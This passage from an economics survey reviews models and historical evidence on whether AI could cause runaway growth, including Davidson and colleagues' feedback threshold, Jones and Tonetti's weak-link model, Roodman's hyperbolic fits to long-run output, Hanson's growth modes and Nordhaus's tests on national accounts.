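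Growth of 42% a year is explosive but not runaway, because the rate then stays constant. Three years earlier, Hanson had argued in his model of the capital market that a technology must be useful almost everywhere to speed up the whole economy. A machine that can do most jobs comes closer to meeting that condition than anything he had considered then.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the case for explosive growth from AI and gave the same mechanism a central place. If AI can do human work, the economy can double its workforce along with its factories. That alone would double output, and the larger economy could also pay for more research, which would raise output further. They added that an AI workforce could expand quickly, and that automating many jobs within a short period would itself cause a surge in growth. They considered nine objections, including regulation, production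 bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it, mainly because of doubts about regulation, physical bottlenecks and the speed of automation.

### Four loops

Hanson's machines replace workers without improving themselves, and Good's machines improve themselves without any economy around them. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) put the two together. In their model, better software makes every chip do more, and better chips make all software run faster. Progress in other fields makes the economy richer, and a richer economy buys more chips. Growth runs away if

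f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of work that AI does in one area: producing goods (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) or all other research (A). Each β measures how quickly ideas in its field get harder to find, and α is the share of income that goes to machinery, about a third.

The sum is the further percentage increase in computing power that would eventually result if the economy had 1% more of it, counting both the number of chips and how well they are used. Software research would gain f_S% more effort, which would make software f_S/β_S% better. Chip research works the same way. The terms for general research and production count the extra output, part of which buys more chips. The factor 1/(1−α) appears because extra output also pays for more machinery, which raises output again. If the sum is greater than 1, each round of increases is bigger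 than the last.

The paper sets β_S at 1, β_H at 0.2 and β_A at 3.1, so ideas get harder to find very slowly in chips and very quickly in the rest of science. With complete automation the terms would be:

| What AI automates completely | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1/1 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 1/0.2 | 5.00 |
| All other research | 1/(0.67 × 3.1) | 0.48 |
| Production of goods | 1 | 1.00 |
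| Everything | | 7.48 |

If AI does the same share of the work everywhere, the sum passes 1 when that share passes 1/7.48, or about 13%. The threshold is 1/6, or 17%, if AI works only on software and chip research, and 1/5, or 20%, if it works only on chip research. If AI works only on software research, the sum just reaches 1 when AI does all of it. Software would then improve exponentially, and growth would run away if β_S were slightly below 1. Automating all the world's research outside chips and software, but no production, would bring the sum to only 0.48.

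The low thresholds come almost entirely from chips. If β_H were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the threshold for chip research alone would rise from 20% to 40%, and the one for automation everywhere from 13% to 20%. The estimate behind β_H comes from a period when the industry could keep shrinking transistors, and Thorstad's objection that the best transistors are now about ten atoms across applies directly to it.

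Crossing the line also doesn't mean that anything dramatic happens soon. Suppose that chips improve by 40% a year when AI takes over part of chip research, and that software, spending and the number of engineers stay the same. The equation for chips is then dH/dt = 0.4 × H^(1 − 0.2 + f), and it gives these dates:

| Share of chip research done by AI | Time until chip quality becomes infinite |
|---|---|
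| 20% | Never (steady exponential growth) |
| 25% | 50 years |
| 40% | 12.5 years |
| 60% | 6 years |
| 100% | 3 years |

For decades, an economy that had just passed the threshold would look almost exactly like one just short of it. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, the transition takes six years. A transition that fast requires automation well beyond the threshold, so it depends on how much research AI takes over and how soon, which the threshold does not specify. It also depends on two unstated assumptions in the condition. The first is that many new AI researchers can all be put to use at once. The second is that the f's stay the same as computing power grows, which holds only if machines can make up fairly easily for a shortage of human work.

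### A million researchers at once

In July 2026 Trammell, the head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, criticised the assumption about researchers in the usual growth models, without singling out Davidson and colleagues. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to make its robots more quickly or cheaply. However many engineers join the team, the factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find, install and test an improvement before anyone can build on it. Two teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one. The usual models allow for some duplicated work, but they still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

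Trammell proposes that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing up and recombining their work, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If these means improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, growth still runs away, but later. If they improve just fast enough to keep progress exponential, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising.

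The chip example shows how much the middle case could matter. If all chip research were automated, the supply of researchers would grow in proportion to chip quality, H. If the industry's ability to use them grew only as H^0.4, progress would be the same as if AI did 40% of the work, and the model would reach infinity in 12.5 years instead of 3.

Nobody has measured that exponent. Trammell calls it an important question that people have barely studied, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents one well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share everything they find, so they should be much easier to coordinate than people. They may also develop better judgement about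 which experiments to try, which would speed up research without adding researchers. His argument therefore weakens forecasts of the date more than it weakens the claim that growth would speed up.

### The slowest part of the journey

The main disagreement among economists comes from the assumption about the f's. If a journey consists of an hour's drive to the airport and an hour's flight, making the flight instantaneous would halve the travel time. No further improvement in aircraft could shorten the journey, because the drive, its weak link, would still take an hour.

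The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is 1, a task that gets cheaper keeps the same share of total spending because people buy proportionally more of it, and endless improvement in that task raises output without limit. When σ is below 1, as in the journey example, where it is 0.5, the cheaper task takes a shrinking share of spending and the scarce tasks limit total output.

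Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They asked how AI could be reconciled with steady past growth, given that machines have long been taking over tasks. As machines take over tasks, workers move into the remaining ones, so the scarce tasks get more labour each year and output keeps rising. But the growing sectors also become a smaller share of the economy. The two effects can cancel, which leaves growth steady while automation continues. In their models, growth could still run away if AI automated all the work of both producing goods and finding ideas.

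Charles Jones, one of the three, and Christopher Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, turned the idea into a forecast. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some set of tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

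| σ | Infinite software (s = 2%) | Infinite output on a third of the economy | Infinite output on half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% richer | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |
| 1 | Infinitely richer | Infinitely richer | Infinitely richer |

The claim that infinite software would make the United States just 2% richer is based on software's share of the economy, which is about 2%. The figure is right if σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is 0.5. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1%. They chose 0.3 because most estimates of how easily machinery replaces labour are below 1, and they argue that replacing one task with another must be harder still.

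The calculation covers only what software does now. If software were free, people would also use it for things they currently do by hand, but the formula omits this because it keeps the list of tasks fixed. The calculation is therefore a good reply to the claim that cheap code alone would transform the economy, but a much weaker guide to the effects of an AI that goes on to take over other jobs.

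The second half of the paper has a full model in which a machine or a person can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people do, so they take over more tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti find that since 1950 machines' productivity at their tasks has grown about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity at theirs. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the private economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth, because machines would have kept improving only at tasks that were already cheap.

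Automation also leads to more automation in the model. A richer economy spends more on research, better ideas improve the machines, and the machines take over more tasks, including tasks in research. Jones and Tonetti calculate Φ, the percentage by which a 1% rise in output eventually raises output through its effects on research and automation. Growth runs away if Φ is above 1. Φ plays the same role as the sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition.

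In one run of the model, AI continues the pattern of the past, and Φ is 0.95. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people are 13% richer in 2060 than they would have been at a constant 2%. In the other run, every machine in the economy improves as fast as machines in the computer industry have, and Φ is 2.06. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

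Even the slow scenario leads to high growth eventually. When Φ is below 1, growth in the model settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth, taken as 1% a year. With Φ at 0.95, that gives 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate because Φ is so close to 1. The long-run rate is also very sensitive to the estimate of Φ, since 0.90 would give 9% and 0.98 would give 49%.

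Jones and Tonetti also tried three assumptions about the last tasks. In the slow scenario, the growth rate falls back to about 0.5% if machines never manage 3% of tasks, runs away if machines eventually do everything, and rises gradually, as just described, if the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths could not be told apart from growth statistics for the next 75 years, until about 2100.

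### Numbers that moved

The paper is marked as preliminary, with a warning that the numbers may change. The figures above come from the version of 29 March 2026, and the numbers for the fast scenario are higher in a later version from May.

| | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI continues the past: growth at the three marked dates | 2.2%, 2.5%, 2.9% | 2.3%, 2.6%, 3.0% |
| Everything improves like computers: growth at the three marked dates | 4.2%, 6.1%, 9.6% | 4.7%, 7.3%, 13.0% |
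| Same scenario: income at the last marked date, compared with the old trend | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

The May figures come from the slides of a talk by Jones, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). The slow scenario hardly changed between March and May, but in Jones's February slides it had growth rising to 4.3%. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the newer version puts the 13% at 2040 and uses an elasticity of 0.2 instead of 0.3. A lower elasticity slows growth if nothing else changes, so other inputs must have changed as well.

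The elasticity of 0.2 also explains why two estimates of the gain from automating cognitive work are so close, even though they assume different shares for that work. In March, Jones and Tonetti calculated that infinitely good machines doing all cognitive work, which they took to be a third of the economy, would raise output by 18%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on the subject, reports a gain of 19% from automating cognitive work that makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives nearly the same gain for the larger share if σ falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

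The rate of automation is the most doubtful input to Jones and Tonetti's forecast. To estimate how many tasks machines took over in each decade, they asked an AI system, ChatGPT's Deep Research, to list the tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated. The whole forecast depends on the gap between how fast machines and workers improve in the private economy. If the true rate of automation was half what the system reported, that gap shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to check how consistent the answers are, which would reveal random errors but not a bias shared by every run.

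### Where the models part

Both 2026 papers examine whether a 1% gain feeds back as a gain of more than 1%, and in both, growth runs away once machines can do everything. They differ on how growth reaches that point, and their largest difference is over the elasticity.

Suppose AI accounts for half the cost of chip research and σ is 0.5. The loop through chips then has a score of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, far above the threshold of 1. But as computing power becomes plentiful, it makes up less of the cost of research, and a further 1% of it helps less. Once computing power per engineer has risen fourfold, AI's share of the cost has dropped from 50% to 20%, and the score is down to 1. After a tenfold rise, the share is 9% and the score 0.45. Progress would speed up and then slow down, unless AI kept taking over more of the engineers' work. The condition of Davidson and colleagues assumes an elasticity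 of 1, so the share never drops.

There is a hint of this in existing data. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already do more than 85% of the tasks in the computer and electronics industry, yet growth has not run away. Most of those tasks are factory work, not research, so this doesn't refute the 20% threshold. It does show that when the machines doing the automated tasks are already cheap, the number of those tasks is a poor guide to how much benefit more computing power would bring.

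In AI research, the scarce input may be experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that software progress could run away without new hardware, since testing a new algorithm takes a lot of computing time and a million extra AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) frames the objection in terms of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and thinking. Abundant thinking can replace experiments if σ is above 1 but not if it is below 1. The low elasticities measured for the whole economy may not apply inside an AI laboratory, because researchers can choose experiments more carefully when thinking is abundant.

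Bayesian Investor thinks the elasticity matters much less than the speed of automation. In this view, the weak links are weak because people are slow to improve, and they will disappear once robots can do general work as well as a typical person, which the blog expects by about 2030. Growth would then be at least 30% a year by 2040. The argument is that AI became a general learner about a decade ago, too recently to show up in data series ending between 2017 and 2023, and that the remaining obstacles to good robots are ordinary hardware engineering. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, expect people to keep doing some work for several more decades, such as running a kindergarten class or calming a confused dementia patient at night.

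By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, as they have in the private economy, people's share would fall to 1% in about 170 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would take 70 years. Reaching 1% by 2030 would take about 42% a year, ten times the fastest rate in the paper. The paper's own rates rise over time, so its dates are earlier than these. AI has advanced far faster in the past two years than anything in those data series, but mostly in work done on a screen. Extending the trend to plumbing and nursing requires guessing how robots will develop, and even very good robots would have to be manufactured by the hundred million.

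The criticism of Jones and Tonetti seems strongest on whether research is automated ahead of everything else. In their model, research uses the same mixture of machines and people as the rest of the economy, so it is automated at the same pace as haircuts and house-building. Davidson and colleagues give each kind of research its own f, so in their model growth can run away once AI does more than a fifth of chip research, even if people still do everything else. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the Jones–Tonetti model has a single stock of ideas, which improves all machines together, so it cannot represent AI that makes better AI. AI companies are trying to automate their own research before anyone else's, and how far they have got is an empirical question.

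Coey also objects that the model contains no digital workers whose numbers can grow through investment, and that it takes its parameters for how ideas produce other ideas from history, although AI might change them by helping scientists search and recombine earlier work. His last objection is that the model spreads innovation over all tasks, when solving whichever task was holding everything up would be very profitable. This objection is weaker than it sounds. Firms have always had a reason to automate their most expensive bottlenecks, and Jones and Tonetti's accounting assumes that they start with the tasks where labour costs most, so the historical pace already includes that incentive. Coey concedes the larger difficulty, that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build into a model.

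Even the fast scenario should not be taken literally past the point where machines can do every task. The model has only two inputs, machines and labour, so no input can then run short and income goes to infinity. A real economy would still need land, energy and raw materials. Conversable Economist makes this point against high growth forecasts in general, and Bayesian Investor, who expects growth several times faster than Jones and Tonetti's main scenario, agrees that energy or something like it would become the next weak link. None of these models includes such a constraint, so they can be used to estimate when human labour would stop holding growth back, but not how fast an economy would grow under the remaining limits.

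## What thousands of years of growth data show

In economic models, the answer to the main question depends on feedbacks that nobody has measured well, so several writers have looked instead at whether growth has sped up before. One of Thorstad's critics argued that if growth has been rising for thousands of years, we might normally expect further acceleration. The evidence for such a long rise depends on figures that become very unreliable more than a few centuries back.

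### Where the numbers come from

Historians estimate world output in the distant past by multiplying the population by an estimated income per person. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so changes in output before then mostly reflect changes in population. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates that world output in 10,000 BC was $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people with incomes of $400 a year each.

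The population figures come from a few ancient censuses and from guesses about how many people each way of getting food could support. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas provides most of the figures for the centuries BC, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman explains that authors have largely copied and adjusted one another's figures. One database lists uncertainties of 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

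The income figures are also shaky. In 1998 the economic historian Brad De Long published a series going back to one million BC. He estimated early incomes from population growth, using a relation he had found between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, when faster population growth went with higher incomes. Roodman objects that people were escaping subsistence in that period, whereas in the earlier one they were stuck there. De Long estimated that income per person rose by a fifth between AD 1 and 1000, while later estimates by Angus Maddison, the leading authority on historical output, show it falling slightly. De Long also multiplied growth since 1800 by four to allow for better and more varied goods. Finney, who learned of this from a draft of Hanson's, was alarmed and wondered how meaningful such long comparisons could be.

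Only a handful of population estimates exist for the time before 10,000 BC. In 1960 the ecologist Edward Deevey put the human population at 125,000 in one million BC, one million in 300,000 BC and 3.3 million in 25,000 BC. Hanson dismissed these as forty-year-old speculations and used two newer estimates: about 10,000 people two million years BC, from genetic evidence, and half a million around 750,000 BC, from a 1984 article by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman doubts both. The genetic evidence covers only the breeding population from which living people descend, not everyone alive at the time. Weiss's estimate doesn't match his own inputs, since 34.5 million square kilometres at 0.28 people per square kilometre gives 9.65 million people, not half a million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the article contained a mistake. If the larger number were right, more people would have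 been alive 750,000 years ago than when farming began, so the number of hunters would not have grown steadily.

### One curve to infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a runaway curve to 2,000 years of world population. In their equation,

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is the size of the population, s sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly growth speeds up with size. This is Sandberg's equation again, with 1 + B as the exponent φ, so growth runs away if B is anything above zero. They calculated that the population would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The choice of day was evidently a joke, but the curve did fit the past very well. Roodman notes in a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he worked for, that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after the article came out, and has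 since halved.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the curve. A larger population has more inventors, and each invention raises everyone's productivity because using an idea doesn't use it up. Near subsistence, people turn higher productivity into more children, and the cycle repeats. Kremer extended the population series back a million years and estimated B at slightly above 1, which means that each doubling took about half as long as the one before.

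Roodman applied the idea to output since 10,000 BC. To allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, which alter everything that comes after them, he adapted the mathematics used to price financial options. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next doublings would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's own median date is earlier, 2047, because his fitted curve considerably overstates how fast the economy was growing in 2019.

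Roodman simulated 10,000 histories starting from 10,000 BC, and actual output stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. Under the model, starting from output in 2019, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about one in 10⁶⁹. Roodman doesn't take this literally. He treats the infinity as a sign that some neglected factor is about to matter, following Johansen and Sornette (2000), who had also fitted runaway growth to population and economic data in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. One candidate is natural resources. When he added to the model a stock of resources that production depletes, simulated output shot up and then fell to zero. He concluded that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it could grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse.

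Roodman checked whether errors in the early data could have produced his result. When he raised or lowered the ancient figures, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, the projected date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But he moved them all in the same direction, so the test doesn't cover errors that differ from one date to the next, which could create an acceleration that never happened or hide a real one. A few early figures can also greatly change the result. With Deevey's three estimates included, the model put humanity's chance of ever taking off, as of one million BC, at only about 2%. Without them, take-off from 10,000 BC was almost certain.

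### Three growth modes

Hanson thought the series looked more like a staircase. Economists routinely describe growth within a single period as exponential, so his *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes the whole of history as a succession of exponentials, which he called growth modes. A new mode starts in a small part of the economy, grows faster than everything around it, and eventually becomes large enough to determine the overall growth rate.

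In the May 2000 version, he first added exponentials together and needed four of them. He then tried a formula with an extra parameter for each transition, which let a new mode replace the old one abruptly or blend with it slowly, and needed only three modes. He listed the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings while it lasted |
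|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

The average error of this model was 1.7%, against 1.8% for the four added exponentials and 10% for the best simple runaway curve, which reached infinity in 2004. The gap somewhat overstates the advantage of the growth modes, because each of Hanson's two models has eight numbers to adjust, a simple runaway curve has two or three, and there are only 54 data points. The errors also measure the distance from De Long's series with Hanson's replacements, not from actual growth.

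Hanson argued that the change to farming was abrupt because farmers and hunters compete for the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, which made the change to industry so gradual that industry overtakes the older economy only in 2020 in his model. Finney found this puzzling, and he also doubted that industry could double every 6.3 years when the real economy took about 15. Hanson replied that halfway through a transition the growth rate is only half of what it will be at the end. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), he still held that the world was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years.

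Hanson found a possible trace of the industrial mode in its early days. The number of scientific journals had doubled every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took about a century to double. If modes begin this way, the next one might already exist as something small that grows much faster than the economy. He thought it at least suggestive that computer hardware had been doubling every year or two for decades.

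### "Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?"

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would differ from the present one by about as much as earlier modes had differed from their predecessors. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the table gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. To estimate when the change would come, he calculated when industry would have produced as many doublings as an earlier mode. The comparison with hunting and farming gives dates that have already passed, 1976 or 1996, while the comparison with brain growth gives 2072.

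The precision is misleading, because there have been only two transitions between human economies, and by Hanson's own dating the second was not yet half complete. The third speed-up compares the size of animal brains with the size of the human economy, which he admitted are not directly comparable. His sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well, but it gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years. The draft that Finney read in March 2000 still used Deevey's population figures and split the hunting era into two modes, one doubling every 1.4 million years and the other every 130,000. The second mode was only about ten times faster than the first, and another speed-up of that size would make the next doubling time about seven months.

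His published forecasts also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, from June 1998, Hanson (1998) expected a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of the final version, from December 2000, he kept the three modes, each growing roughly a hundred times faster than the one before, and wrote that this "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century that doubles in days, not years. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2004), he narrowed the forecast to a doubling time of seven to sixteen days, within about seventy years.

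In September 1998 Hanson told Vinge that he saw no reason to expect faster acceleration than the world had already experienced. Eighteen months later he announced his revised paper to the mailing list under the title *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, and said that it basically predicted a singularity in the next century. By April 2000 he was calling this "a fantastic and radical prediction". He had not entirely changed his position, since he had posted his first forecast three months before he criticised Vinge. If past acceleration came in jumps of a hundredfold or more, another jump of the same size could produce an economy that doubles in weeks.

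Hanson uses "singularity" here to mean a sudden jump to a much faster growth rate. He did not accept that it put a wall across the future, as Vinge did, and he predicted what would come after it. He also thought it "quite unreasonable to expect" an endless series of ever faster modes, because growth would run into physical limits within a few decades at most. Roodman has pointed out that repeatedly applying the forecasting method produces such a series. If the next mode doubled output every two weeks for ten doublings, then gave way to one 150 times faster, and the pattern continued, all the later modes together would take about a day. Output would reach infinity about 20 weeks after the two-week mode began. So whether growth comes in steps or along a runaway curve matters less for where the forecast ends than for what we should expect to see before then.

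Hanson restated the argument for engineers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. He now put the past speed-ups at 60-fold and 250-fold, and expected the next economy to double in a week to a month. Dividing the article's 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months, so his range fits the six-year figure from the 2000 paper better. He thought the transition was either overdue or due by about 2075. If it resembled the Industrial Revolution, the economy would begin to double every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal, and two years after that it might have grown a millionfold.

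Hanson also argued in the essay that an improvement confined to one sector could not cause the jump, as in his 1998 model of the capital market. He thought a change in human labour could, and argued from his 2001 model that machines able to do most mental work would be enough. He stressed that the forecast did not depend on how quickly machines became more intelligent. He doubted that anyone would soon build such machines by finding a theory of intelligence or by collecting facts in a database, and thought copying human brains was more likely to work.

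This explanation doesn't lead to a doubling time of weeks. A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* quoted Hanson's calculation that machine intelligence would make world output double every 18 months, which is some forty times slower than the pace he got from the history of growth modes. Hanson expected innovation in computers to speed up too, which would close part of the gap. The economic argument supports very fast growth, but the figure of a few weeks comes only from the two or three past ratios.

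### How much the early figures can bear

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) tested Kremer's claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also examined archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not analysed before. He concluded that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that almost nothing shows this continued a longer trend. A single change of pace fits the evidence at least as well.

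Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who defended the accelerating reading in the discussion that followed, showed how much it depends on the population estimate for AD 1. If the world's population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same pace from 10,000 BC to AD 1 would have multiplied it by 13,000, turning 4 million people into 52 billion. Growth must therefore have sped up at some point during the farming era. But the estimate for AD 1 is uncertain by 75%. If there were more people then than usually estimated, so that the population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase before AD 1, which is quite plausible, and the acceleration disappears.

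Garfinkel's own fit to the population data up to 1700 put B somewhere between −0.2 and 0.5. Since this range includes zero, he could not reject steady exponential growth. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly been testing whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's paper, although any B above zero leads to infinity. At 0.3, for example, each doubling would take about 81% as long as the last. Garfinkel's range is consistent with both steady and runaway growth, so this evidence can't establish which one occurred in the farming era.

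Roodman also complained that people compare curves without saying what errors would count against a fit. With an error term free to absorb every discrepancy, he wrote, one could fit the outline of the Manhattan skyline to world population. His objection applies to Hanson's errors of 1.7% and 10%. Roodman's own model does predict what errors to expect, but the data don't match its predictions. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 came out higher than in about 95% of the simulated futures. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even given the earlier growth. He accepted that growth may come in episodes, though he knew of no simple theory that produces them.

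Christiano favoured the smooth curve by default because it is simpler, and because three exponentials fit the better-documented years since 1500 very badly. Garfinkel answered that foragers, farmers and industrial societies seem to grow for different reasons. Nomadic foragers can't accumulate much, for instance, and farmers had no fossil fuels and almost no organised research. Christiano objected that a long list of differences makes a sudden break harder to explain, since they would all have to change at about the same time. Garfinkel thought they had changed at roughly the same time, and that some of the changes had caused others.

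They agreed more about the forecast than about the history. Christiano said that extrapolating from the past left him at "maybe, maybe not", which he still thought was an important step away from assuming that the future will resemble recent decades. Hardly anyone disputes that growth is much faster now than in the distant past. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the modern phase as by far the fastest and much the shortest, and leaves open whether it came from continuous acceleration or a new mode of growth. This history shows people who demand extraordinary evidence of a future speed-up that large ones have happened before, but it gives no reliable rule for when the next will come.

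### After the 1960s

In the 1998 exchange, Alexander Chislenko warned that people always watch the quantity that is about to peak, a mistake that is easy to make at the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve. Sandberg's example was world population, whose growth had by then been slowing for thirty years. Von Foerster and his colleagues had chosen population shortly before its growth began to slow. When Roodman fitted his model to population, with the fall in birth rates included, the median date for reaching infinity was 2175.

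Output may be another case. Slate Star Codex's essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* describes how the world economy's doubling time fell along a nearly straight line that pointed to infinite growth in the early twenty-first century, until the trend broke. A comment quoted on the web page *Hyperbolic growth* puts world growth at about 6% a year in 1965 and about 3.5% after the economy had doubled three more times. By Roodman's estimate of B, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate, to about 19%.

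Each further year of ordinary growth also pushes back the predicted date of infinity. Roodman's model gave a median date of 2031 using data up to 2000, and 2047 using data up to 2019. The median date was therefore 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019.

A change in Kremer's cycle is a plausible cause of the break. People in richer countries stopped having more children as their incomes rose, so a larger economy no longer led to a proportionally larger number of inventors. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report by Davidson for Coefficient Giving, finds no sign that growth in income per person has sped up in the leading countries since 1900, and some sign that it has slowed. If machines can do research, the economy could again turn output into more inventors by building them. Anyone who expects the old trend to resume is therefore relying on a claim about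 AI. The historical growth data can't support that claim, because the trend ended when extra income stopped leading to more children.

Slower growth also counts against Hanson's preferred model of the growth modes. That model has industry taking over in 2020 with a final doubling time of 6.3 years, so the economy should by then have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years. The actual doubling took 19 years. Hanson tested both of his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting the twentieth century. The model that adds four exponentials predicted a 35-fold increase in output, very close to the 37-fold increase in his series, while the preferred model predicted only a 22-fold increase. The added exponentials include an industrial mode with a 15-year doubling time, which is also closer to actual growth since 2000. This model leaves the next mode's doubling time anywhere between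 weeks and years.

The idea of growth modes fits the slowdown better than the runaway curve does, because it predicts steady growth in most years. That also makes it hard to test. The commenter on Overcoming Bias complained that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, because if growth took off in 2130, Hanson would be right but most of his readers would be dead. On the 2008 essay's timetable, there would be only a few years' warning. Ordinary growth today is strong evidence against a runaway curve that should already be steep, but only weak evidence against a new mode that begins in the 2040s.

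## Tests on national accounts and research productivity

Before economic growth runs away, signs of it might appear in other figures, such as the division of income between workers and the owners of machines. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) lists such signs and checks them against American data. Nordhaus, a Yale economist, uses "singularity" to mean runaway growth. The results below come from the version of the paper he first circulated in 2015.

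### What the data should show

In Nordhaus's model, the outcome depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace labour. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, capital that keeps improving takes a growing share of income. Each further improvement then adds more to output, so growth speeds up even though technology improves at a constant rate. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson quotes a typical simulation with a constant amount of labour, capital that becomes 10% more effective every year, and an elasticity of 1.25.

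In a simplified version, capital's share of income is θ, and the capital stock and output both grow at the rate g. Capital's 10% improvement and its growth in quantity each raise output in proportion to θ, so g = θ × (10% + g). Solving for g gives 10% × θ/(1 − θ). At an elasticity of 1.25, θ rises by 2% of its own value each year, and wages grow 80% (1/1.25) as fast as output.

| Year | Capital's share of income | Output growth | Wage growth |
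|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| 25 | 49% | 10% | 8% |
| 40 | 67% | 20% | 16% |
| 50 | 82% | 44% | 35% |
| 60 | 100% | Infinite | Infinite |

Nordhaus chose the 10% for illustration, so the dates mean little. The more useful prediction is that several variables should move together for decades before growth becomes explosive. He derived six predictions from his full model and compared each with the data.

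| If runaway growth is near | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It had slowed |
| Capital's share of income heads towards 100% | It was rising, by about 0.5% of its value a year |
| Capital goods get cheaper very quickly | Outside computing, their prices fell slowly |
| The capital stock grows faster than output | It was slowly shrinking relative to output |
| Information capital becomes most of the capital stock | Its share was rising slowly |
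| Wage growth speeds up | It had slowed |

Four of the six predictions failed. The other two held, but if the trends continued, capital's share and information capital's share would still take about a century to reach the levels associated with runaway growth. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. A commenter on the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity* doubted some details of the model, such as its very high share of information capital, but accepted the main result. Based only on economic arguments like this, the commenter would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but still saw a meaningful chance that it comes soon.

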